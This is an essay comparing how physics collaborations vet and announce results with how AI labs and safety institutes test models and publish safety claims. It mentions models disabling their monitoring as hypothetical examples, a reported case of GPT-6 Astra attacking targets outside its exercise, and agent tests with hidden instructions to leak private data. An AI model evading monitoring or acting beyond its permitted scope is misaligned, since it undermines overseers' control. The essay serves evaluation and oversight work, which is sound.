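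Selection could do more harm in a safety test. Suppose a lab trains 27 variants that all misbehave in 1% of tasks, tests each on 300 tasks, and releases one that had no failures. Each variant has only a 5% chance of passing every task, but there's a 74% chance that at least one will. The lab could then truthfully report 300 trials without a failure, but that would be almost no evidence that the variant is safe. It should retest the chosen variant on new tasks.

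Companies also choose which tests to mention. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 benchmarks in announcements of 139 models released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% each appeared in only one company's announcements, and 38.5% in the announcement of just one model. The study left out model cards, where labs report many of their safety results. A company may have good reasons for choosing an unusual benchmark, but readers can't tell whether it chose the benchmark for those reasons or because its model did well.

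Error bars are not yet routine either. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from early 2026, notes that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". According to Executive Gov, NIST's draft guidance recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. NIST also warns that some ways of calculating benchmark scores give invalid estimates of uncertainty.

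Readers often can't calculate the uncertainty themselves. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), labs that make a claim such as "the model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts" typically keep the attempts secret and don't publish the grading instructions. Labs have good reasons to keep the attempts secret, but publishing the number of trials wouldn't help an attacker.

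### Which mistake costs more?

Physicists demand five sigma for a discovery but only 95% confidence (about 1.6 sigma) for an upper limit. Grosso and colleagues explain the difference by the consequences of being wrong. After a false discovery, thousands of people may reorganise their work around a particle that doesn't exist, whereas if physicists wrongly rule a particle out, someone will probably find it later.

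An AI lab that copied both standards would need near certainty to warn people about a danger, but would accept a 1 in 20 risk of error when telling them there wasn't one. This would be backwards, because false reassurance can lead to the release of a dangerous model, and people may get hurt before anyone checks again.

Suppose a lab's old model disabled its monitoring in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and the lab tries its new model on 1,000 tasks. If nothing has changed, the lab expects one incident. A five-sigma rule would require ten incidents before the lab could say that the new model was worse. If the new model were five times as bad, the lab would have a 3% chance of seeing that many. A threshold of four incidents would catch the change nearly three-quarters of the time and give a false alarm about 2% of the time.

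A lab that applied the four-incident rule to 100 kinds of behaviour would also get about two false alarms with every new model, and staff might start to ignore the alarms. The lab can do what Rosenfeld recommended and repeat the test with new tasks, but it should hold the release until it has the answer. In the meantime, it could issue a warning, just as ATLAS and CMS showed people their 750 GeV bump along with its significance. The five-sigma rule allowed them to do this because it restricts only physicists' use of the word "discovery".

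Reassurance should need much more evidence than a warning, and Kaur shows how to calculate how much. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially gives even odds that the model is dangerous. The regulator should approve the release only if the evidence shifts the odds toward "acceptable" by a factor of at least 100. If "dangerous" means a failure rate of 1% and "acceptable" means half that, this takes 915 trials without a failure. It takes 9,204 if the dangerous rate is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

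Announcing a discovery and taking a precaution need different thresholds of evidence. If ignoring a real danger is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, a precaution is worth taking once the probability of danger passes about 1%, which is far too low a probability for physicists to announce a new particle.

### Are the labs' own thresholds enough?

Many labs publish capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to add safeguards or take other precautions. These look like standards fixed in advance. The LIGO and Virgo collaborations similarly must approve the statistical significance needed for a detection before an observing run starts.

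But a capability threshold only describes how much ability is too much. A lab also needs a rule for how sure its researchers must be, as LIGO had for its physicists.

A lab that hasn't decided beforehand what evidence would show that it has crossed a threshold can pick the convenient rule afterwards. For example, Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research was a twofold speed-up. The company's private estimate was just under two, but the true figure could have been higher. If a lab crosses the threshold only when its best estimate exceeds two, Anthropic was below it. If a lab has to show that the true figure is less than two, Anthropic had not done so.

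A lab can also rewrite its policy. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies policy changes that labs didn't disclose. If a lab can quietly move a threshold after seeing a model's score, the threshold isn't fixed in advance, even if it was published years ago.

A better rule might be "We will treat the model as over the threshold unless we find no failures in 600 new tasks for each of these 20 behaviours." This puts the burden of proof on the lab, allows for the number of tests, and leaves little to argue about later. Ideally, all labs would use the same rule, as physicists do, so that no lab could release its model first by setting a lower standard.

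No rule of this kind can cover the rarest dangers. Kaur calculates that if a lab can run 100,000 trials, even finding no failures is weak evidence about failures rarer than about 1 in 70,000. A lab worried about such failures should say that its tests can't rule them out and explain what other evidence it is relying on.

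## Who decides what may be said in public?

Once a result is strong enough to announce, someone has to decide who will announce it and how to word it. Physics collaborations give part of this job to a speakers committee, which chooses who presents results and checks their slides. At an AI lab, managers decide. If several labs wanted to make a safety claim together, they would need a way to agree on careful wording without giving anyone the power to suppress bad news.

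### What a physicist may show

ALICE, one of the four big experiments at the LHC, studies collisions of heavy nuclei. Under its policy (ALICE, 2019), every member institute can analyse all the data, but nobody may show outsiders a graph or number until an authorised person has approved it. Five labels indicate how far the audience should trust what they see. Two are for simulations and detector performance, and the other three mark a result's stages from draft to publication.

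| Label | What it covers | Who approves it | Where members may show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in Progress | An unfinished analysis, too rough for numerical conclusions | The leader of the member's own team | Reports to funders and review committees, student reports, national physics meetings |
| Preliminary | Usually a full result with its uncertainties | The working group's conveners and the Physics Board | Conferences and workshops |
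| Published | The final result | The Editorial Board, after two rounds of comments from the whole collaboration | Anywhere |

ALICE allows only one version of each preliminary physics result, so a group can't keep adjusting a number from one conference to the next. If someone finds an error that changes the result's meaning, ALICE withdraws the graph and documents the mistake in an internal note.

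LHCb has a similar system, but also requires a reference beside each graph, because people copy slides and lose track of where the graphs came from. At regional meetings, members may show their own unapproved results if their group leader agrees, but must mark them "unofficial".

A talk at a big conference goes through several steps at ALICE, which calls its speakers committee the Conference Committee:

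1. The committee receives the invitation and chooses a speaker.
2. The speaker posts draft slides at least a week before the conference, and any member can comment.
3. If the committee asks for a rehearsal, the speaker gives the talk to colleagues, including someone from the committee and an expert on the subject.
4. The speaker's team leader, the working group and the committee approve the slides. After that, the speaker may make only cosmetic changes.
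5. ALICE keeps both the approved slides and the ones the speaker actually used, so anyone can compare them.

The committees also try to share talks fairly. LHCb's *Speakers Bureau Mandate* (2018) lists expertise, contributions to the experiment and colleagues' career needs among the criteria. According to LHCb's *Information for prospective and invited speakers* (2018), members get points for the talks they have given. These points fade with time, and LHCb may use them to choose between equally deserving candidates. ALICE gives higher priority to young scientists without a permanent job. A talk matters a lot to them because it is one of the few ways to get noticed when a paper has thousands of authors.

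At ALICE, the working group and the Physics Board decide whether a result is right, and they should finish before the rehearsal. A speakers committee chooses who presents it. Keeping the two jobs apart seems wise. Young physicists badly want to give talks, and if the committee that assigns them also judged results, some of them might hesitate to criticise its favourites. The separation isn't complete, since the committee can still decide that an approved graph doesn't suit the occasion.

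### Why members follow the rules

Members have good reason to care what their colleagues publish, because their own names will be on it. ATLAS (2020) describes all its members as equal shareholders of the data and lists them alphabetically on every physics paper. Members also have to earn the right to sign. At ALICE, a new physicist normally waits a year, and a doctoral student waits six months and must do six months of service work for the collaboration.

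An embarrassing paper reflects badly on thousands of collaboration members who didn't work on the analysis, and they get a chance to object. ALICE sends each draft to the whole collaboration for ten working days and asks up to five institutes to read it in detail. Members then have at least five more days to check that the authors have dealt with their comments.

Anyone who is still unhappy with a paper can take their name off it. They keep their job and their access to the data, and they don't have to persuade a majority. Usually only a few people do this, as when about ten of OPERA's 160 members refused to sign its claim about faster-than-light neutrinos. Many more did so on one occasion at CDF, a Fermilab experiment.

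### The paper that 200 physicists didn't sign

CDF was one of two big detectors at the Tevatron, Fermilab's collider. In 2008 a group within the CDF collaboration, led by Paolo Giromini, reported an excess of muons that seemed to start outside the beam pipe, the narrow tube in which the particles collide. The group called these events "ghosts". Known processes seemed to explain fewer than half of them, although the simulations behind this estimate were very uncertain.

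CDF's reviewers made the group remove some speculation about what the unexplained "ghost" events might be. In *Study of multi-muon events produced in p-pbar collisions at sqrt(s)=1.96 TeV* (Aaltonen, Adelman and colleagues, 2008), CDF reported only that it was "presently unable to fully account for" the number and properties of the events, and did not claim a discovery.

Almost a third of CDF's roughly 600 members did not sign the paper, including some entire university groups, according to Physics World's *Fermilab ‘ghosts’ hint at new particles* (2008). Many thought it was premature. The Oxford group wanted CDF to finish studying ordinary explanations first. Mark Lancaster of University College London also removed his name, though he found the effect very interesting and understood why his colleagues wanted others to check it. CDF's co-spokesperson, Jacobo Konigsberg, said it was natural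 for some people to feel uncomfortable about signing a result that might turn out to have a mundane cause.

Within days, Giromini and six other CDF members published a separate paper that proposed three new particles to explain the ghosts. CDF had kept this idea out of its own paper but did not stop them from publishing it under their own names.

Physicists never confirmed the new particles. D0, the Tevatron's other big detector, reported no such excess, but it was not very good at tracking muons that didn't point back to the collision. In 2011 CDF published a much better estimate of how many ghosts came from ordinary particles called pions and kaons decaying in flight, but it still could not account for all the events (Aaltonen, Álvarez González and colleagues, 2011, *Improved determination of the sample composition of dimuon events*).

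The 2008 paper lists 45 institutions and the 2011 paper lists 57, including Oxford and Lancaster. Evidently they kept their place in the collaboration after refusing to sign the earlier one, and could change their minds after more work.

CDF's members probably could not have agreed about the ghosts, so requiring unanimity might have delayed the paper for years. Requiring everyone to sign would have led readers to think that 600 experts stood behind it. Because members could withhold their names, CDF could publish while showing that many of the people who knew the detector well were not ready to endorse the result.

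Leaving names off a paper is a crude way to record disagreement. The paper shows who signed, but readers have to find out elsewhere who didn't and why. The number of missing names is also a poor guide to whether the result is wrong. OPERA lost a much smaller share of its members than CDF did, and its result was certainly wrong. A sentence from each dissenter about what they wanted to check would have been more useful than a count.

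### Leaks and delays

ATLAS forbids its members to share internal documents or results before publication. On 21 April 2011 somebody broke this rule, and the summary of an internal note appeared on a physicists' blog. *This Week's Rumor*, the post that publicised it, lists the note's four authors and its title, which reported the "observation" of a particle that might be the Higgs boson.

CERN's spokesman confirmed that the note was genuine but said ATLAS had not endorsed it, according to Physics Today's *CERN says Higgs particle speculation is premature* (2011). A physicist named Stone put it more strongly in Live Science's *Scientists Abuzz Over Controversial Rumor that God Particle Has Been Detected*: "this 'result' is not a result until the collaboration officially releases it."

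Many ATLAS physicists spent their Easter holiday examining the claim, as Brumfiel reported in *Leaks of Confidential Data Add New Challenge to Hunt for the Higgs*. On 8 May ATLAS published an official analysis with more data. The bump had disappeared, according to *Excess what excess ATLAS clarifies*. Physicists found the Higgs boson a year later at a different mass.

Guido Tonelli, who led CMS at the time, thought such leaks were probably unavoidable. All 3,000 members needed access to the data, partly to check new findings. Even if 99.9% of them kept quiet, the remaining three could still cause a leak. Tonelli said he would do little more than talk to a leaker. Collaborations seem to accept an occasional false alarm so that thousands of people can look for mistakes.

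Members of large physics collaborations complain more about the wait. ATLAS admits that approval can be "a long and sometimes painful process" and can outlast a student's or young researcher's time there. Unusual methods may take longer to approve, which can discourage people from trying them. ATLAS lets students include their own unpublished results in their theses and present them at national conferences, and it sometimes releases a shorter note before the paper is ready.

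The long alphabetical author list also hides who did the work. ATLAS records this in internal notes but doesn't want to publish them, because it worries that the people who did the final analysis would get all the credit over those who spent years calibrating the detector. Labs could run into the same problem if they rewarded staff for surprising safety findings but not for building the tests.

### What labs hold back

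AI labs also require researchers to get approval before they publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules. Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind told the newspaper that the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

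A six-month wait would not surprise anyone at ATLAS. More worryingly, ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. Physics reviewers are supposed to stop results that may be wrong, but a company can also have reasons to stop correct ones.

Labs also decide when to publish. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments by delaying the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

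OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its economic research. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing findings that made AI look harmful, such as estimates of how many jobs it might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left that September. In a farewell message quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham wrote that the team felt a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member also left.

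OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, answered in an internal memo that the company had to act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that OpenAI also said it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's research. Cunningham now works at METR.

These reports suggest that a lab's approval process can serve its commercial interests as well as accuracy, and a joint committee of managers from several labs would probably have the same fault. But the reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, mostly concern research other than safety evaluations, and don't show that either company has hidden a dangerous test result.

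### A joint claim with its methods withheld

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made a joint announcement, which Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called rare. Each company posted the text on its own website, with its own name first.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

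There is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, since publishing them before people have replaced the weak cryptography could help criminals and spies. But secrecy leaves outside cryptographers with almost nothing to check. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher.

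*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains how outsiders could check such findings. A complete attack, like the one on HAWK, is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A slight speed-up, like the one on AES, is harder to verify. A computer can check a proof of it, but an expert still has to confirm that the proof addresses the right claim.

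The companies could have told readers more without revealing an attack. They didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, each discovery would support the other, as when ATLAS and CMS both see a new particle. If the weaknesses were different, each claim has only one source. Readers would also benefit from knowing whether anyone outside the two companies had tested the findings.

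If an attack works in practice, the lab can prove that it works without revealing the method. A trusted outsider creates a new key and asks the lab to break it, which the lab could hardly do by luck. If the attack works only in theory, a few cryptographers with permission to see the details would have to read them and vouch for the attack.

The word "immediate" also needed explaining. Three US agencies said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. The clearest hint is that the companies brought forward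 their own move to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

### Resigning instead of refusing to sign

Labs usually publish safety reports in the company's name, so an employee who disagrees with a report cannot protest by keeping their name off it. The employee can argue internally, criticise the company in public while still working there, or leave.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet. So at least one senior employee could criticise Anthropic without resigning first.

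David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that OpenAI's habit of fixing problems after they appear "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

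The same article mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make colleagues more careful about what they say.

Robinson is probably the closest example of a lead author who has lost confidence in the process. But Robinson's main complaint was about OpenAI's culture, so readers of those 12 reports can't use it to work out which statements to doubt. When Lancaster took his name off the CDF paper, everyone knew which claim he doubted as soon as the paper came out.

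Resigning gets far more attention than leaving one's name off a paper. But people who resign lose their jobs and their access to the evidence, and the lab loses a critic. Most employees with a modest doubt about one test won't resign over it, and they shouldn't have to. A lab that let them decline to sign would hear about many more of these doubts.

### Could one committee vet several labs' claims?

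Physicists already have a modest version of this. If an ALICE member gives a talk that includes results from several experiments, ALICE's Conference Committee has to agree on the talk with the other experiments' committees. LHCb uses a shared system for some talks about several LHC experiments. The speaker uploads the slides at least a week ahead and must take the other experiments' comments into account.

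These arrangements cover talks that combine different experiments' results. ATLAS doesn't need permission from CMS to announce its own discoveries. A joint committee for AI labs should likewise handle only the claims that labs choose to make together.

A committee could still do some good within that limit. Two labs may mean different things when they call their models "low risk", and the committee could make them use the same words for the same evidence. It could label results so that readers can tell a quick test from a finished study. It could also publish disagreements that would otherwise stay inside the labs or come out months later in a resignation letter.

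The biggest danger of giving each lab a veto is that it would suppress warnings. Suppose five labs each object to 20% of warnings. If they decide independently, only about a third of warnings will get through (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the labs would often object to the same warnings, so more might get through than this figure suggests, but the ones that hurt the whole industry would be the most likely to be blocked.

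A committee could do harm even without a veto, because journalists and officials might learn to ignore anything it hadn't approved. Stone's rule that an unapproved result "is not a result" did little harm in particle physics, because news of the Higgs boson could wait. But if an engineer finds that a model is disabling its monitoring, the finding matters whether or not anyone has approved it.

Competition law is another obstacle. Rival companies in the United States and the European Union generally can't agree to limit how they compete, and a worthy purpose doesn't automatically excuse them. An American engineers' society barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap work would be dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on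 cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers had discussed this at technical meetings.

A committee that only checked evidence and wording would probably carry less legal risk, because companies in many industries set technical standards together. Labs would take a serious legal risk if they used the committee to compare release dates, or agreed to keep quiet about a danger. They should get advice from competition authorities before the first meeting.

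### What powers should it have?

The committee could safely hold these powers:

- Ask for the evidence behind a joint claim, and refuse to endorse the claim if the evidence doesn't support the wording.
- Label joint claims "preliminary" or "reviewed", and publicly withdraw the label if someone finds a serious error. ALICE documents such errors internally, but people who have relied on a safety claim need to know what was wrong with it.
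- Collect signatures from the staff who did the work, and publish short statements from those who decline.
- Hold a rehearsal at which outsiders ask hostile questions before a major announcement.
- Keep every published version of a claim, with its date, so that nobody can quietly change the wording.

It should not be able to:

- Block or delay a claim that a lab makes alone.
- Block or delay a warning from anyone, including a lab's employees.
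- Discuss prices, customers or release dates, or decide whether a lab may release a model.
- Choose who speaks for a lab, or punish people for speaking.
- Stop members from taking evidence of a danger to a government.

A joint reassurance should wait until the committee has reviewed it, but a warning should go out immediately, labelled "unreviewed", and the committee can examine it afterwards. LHCb similarly lets members show "unofficial" results. Some warnings will be wrong. The false Higgs rumour took ATLAS 17 days to correct and ruined the Easter holiday for some people, and a false alarm about AI could do much more harm. But a warning that is never published can't be corrected, whereas a clear label and a quick correction would limit the damage from a false one.

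Each lab could have one seat, but most members would come from outside the industry, and the labs wouldn't choose them alone. No lab should have a veto. A lab that disagrees with a joint claim should be able to withdraw its own name and results, but not stop the others from publishing theirs.

Suppose three labs want to announce that their models disable monitoring in fewer than 1% of a set of office tasks. At one lab, 12 people worked on the evaluation. Nine sign, and three write that the tasks were too easy. The committee thinks the objection has merit, so it decides to label the claim "preliminary" and publish the three's statement beside it, along with each lab's figures. A second lab dislikes this and drops out. The other two publish anyway, and readers can see that only two labs have signed.

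This would work only if people could decline to sign without fear, which is harder when the lab pays their salary. The committee should collect the signatures itself, and labs should promise in their contracts not to punish anyone for declining. The committee could also keep dissenters anonymous and publish only the count, such as "nine of 12 signed", and the dissenters' reasons. Managers may well guess who declined in a team of 12, so the contractual promise would still be needed. If nobody ever declines, everyone may agree, or people may still be afraid to decline.

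## Could safety institutes run such a review in time?

A committee that vets labs' safety claims would need people who can test a model. Governments already employ such people in their safety institutes, which cooperate through an international network of ten members. Its members have published advice on running evaluations and have tested models together three times. But labs often want to release a model within weeks, whereas LIGO and Virgo took five months to announce their first detection of a gravitational wave.

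### What the institutes agree on

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is a much looser group than a physics collaboration, since each institute answers to its own government. For example, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering authoritarian influence among the American aims.

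In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agree that evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for faults, and state how uncertain the results are. They haven't settled how much evaluators should publish, what to do first when time and money are short, or how to test a whole product instead of just the model inside it. They also disagree about how flexible report templates should be and whether every evaluation needs a theory of how what it measures could lead to harm.

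The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a longer document, *Best Practice*, in July. Two of its recommendations would be familiar to physicists. The first is that evaluators use most of their questions to adjust their prompts and settings, and keep 20% to 30% unseen for the final result. LIGO fixed its method on a separate sample for the same reason. The second is that evaluators write and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they receive the model.

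However, the document covers only automated tests of what a model can do, using existing questions. It leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, attempts to break its safeguards, and studies of whether it helps people do something dangerous. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results. So it is little help in reviewing a claim that a model won't sabotage its overseers or that a filter is hard to get around. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks.

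### One model, three scores

The first joint test was the simplest. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose public benchmarks that were probably too easy for the best models, because the aim was to compare the institutes' methods. Two of the benchmarks gave these scores:

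| Institute | School maths problems | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The institutes exchanged code and logs to find out why their maths scores differed. They traced the differences to their limits on the length of the model's answers and to how their programs extracted the final answer.

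The reading comprehension scores differed because the teams used different methods, not because either made a mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving the instructions. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, a lab could have made its model look nearly ten points less dangerous by choosing the British method.

This was a real cross-check, because three teams tested the same model, compared their answers and found a fault that none of them would have noticed alone. But the only published correction is to Singapore's maths score, which was the one that differed from the other two. To avoid checking only the surprising result, the institutes needed to examine the code behind the other two scores just as carefully, and perhaps they did. All three also used the same public questions, so contamination could have raised every score.

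### Sharing the work

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether models are as safe in other languages as they are in English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to get around safety training. On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

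A third AI model also graded the answers. Its grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu answers. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. The model often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. Translation also made some questions unsuitable. One involved copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which was already out of copyright in Canada, where the graders of the Cantonese answers were based.

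Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia the Mandarin ones, but for the other languages the institutes only graded answers that Singapore had collected. They could catch a grading error this way, but probably not a fault in how Singapore had set up the models.

For the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes tested agents and added a second AI grader. They also moved the AI graders' marks to a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human graders, who could still look at it. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others contained hidden instructions to leak private data.

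The agents passed only 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, though failing to complete a harmless task also counted as a failure. Incompetence sometimes made an agent look safer. In Farsi, agents often began a harmful task but couldn't use the tools well enough to finish it. The Canadian team expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Grading was harder than before. One AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. Both AI graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

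In another part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on 119 simulated hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. Some of the tasks were faulty:

- The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really called "encrypt.py". This directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.
- Another task required a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach. Both models failed it all ten times.
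- A keyword search found signs of faults like these in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

Such faults are dangerous in a safety test because they make a model look less capable than it is. They would also mislead every institute that used the same tasks, much as one faulty clock misled OPERA twice. The institutes found them by reading transcripts, which any second team should do before trusting a score.

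The report also needed a more careful final reading. Seah and colleagues write in their analysis that Model E did worse when its output was more random, while Model F was unaffected. But they swap the two models in their list of key findings. The final reading that CMS gives its papers would probably have caught the error.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what every institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them, although Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Adan and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was by choice. The United States did not join the third exercise, and they found no published joint exercise after it.

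The pilot is still the closest the network has come to a cross-check by separate teams, though it mostly tested school maths and reading. The later exercises were larger, but the institutes divided the work more than they repeated it. None of the three exercises checked a lab's safety claim about an unreleased model.

### What institutes may see and publish

The American institute, now called CAISI, tests unreleased models under agreements with the labs. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which helps testers see what a model can do. The announcement doesn't include any results.

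An executive order in June 2026 also lets labs give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline suggested 90 days. The order's text in the Federal Register makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

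The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order also rules out compulsory licensing. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made a similar argument in June, after the government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, apparently at the government's request.

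So the US government can apparently hold back a model, but outsiders can't see what standard it applies. The government finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Britain's institute also relies on labs to give it access voluntarily. The European Commission, by contrast, has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). These powers solve the problem of access, but the Commission still needs enough skilled people to use them.

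It is hard to tell how often institutes publish findings that a lab dislikes. UK AISI's discovery that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its exercise appeared in OpenAI's own system card, so unwelcome results are sometimes published. In the joint exercises, however, Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but don't reveal which scored lower, and Seah and colleagues don't name theirs. This was reasonable in a study of methods, but it means that no lab had to answer for the results.

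Canada's safety institute proposes different levels of disclosure for different audiences in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* The public would get the purpose, method, result and uncertainty of a test. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more sensitive details, and the lab would learn exactly how testers had broken its model. The institute also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the lab. An institute that needs a lab's permission for its next test should disclose that too.

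### How CERN's outside committees differ

The LHCC, CERN's committee of outside experts, has a simpler job, since it reviews plans and progress but not discoveries. Collaborations also take its advice seriously because their experiments need CERN's approval and beam.

By contrast, people want the American and British institutes to judge the result itself. That takes much more access than checking a schedule, and a lab can refuse to give it. Governments could help by making access a condition of releasing a model, as CERN makes review a condition of running an experiment.

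CERN also has one body, the LHCC, give advice and another, the Research Board, make the decisions. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the American order for combining roles. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models the framework covers and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation wants federally funded research centres, which don't depend on the labs for money, to assess the tests. Their staff can work with classified material, so this seems practical, though it would add time.

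### Five months or thirty days?

LIGO and Virgo announced GW150914 on 11 February 2016, 150 days after the signal arrived. They could take that long because the black holes had collided more than a billion years earlier and the delay put nobody in danger. Reviewers of AI models usually have much less time.

| Review or proposal | Time |
|---|---|
| GW150914, from signal to publication | 150 days |
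| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days |
| AI-biology trial, laboratory work only | 8 weeks |
| US framework | Up to 30 days |
| METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 working days |
| Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra | 3 days |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would apply before a much stronger model helps build the next one, which is sensible because a model can do harm inside a lab before any customer uses it.

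The biology trial shows why some questions can't be answered in 30 days. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices basic laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. AI helped with some steps but made no significant difference to how many people completed the three main tasks. This surprised many experts, because models were already beating virologists on written tests.

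In an essay for METR, one of the organisers says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and labs typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The organiser therefore proposes running large trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted.

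Releasing a model before its full review would work only if the lab can undo its decision. If the model runs on the lab's own computers, the lab can tighten its safeguards when a trial finds a problem. It can't take back published weights, so models released that way should get the full review first.

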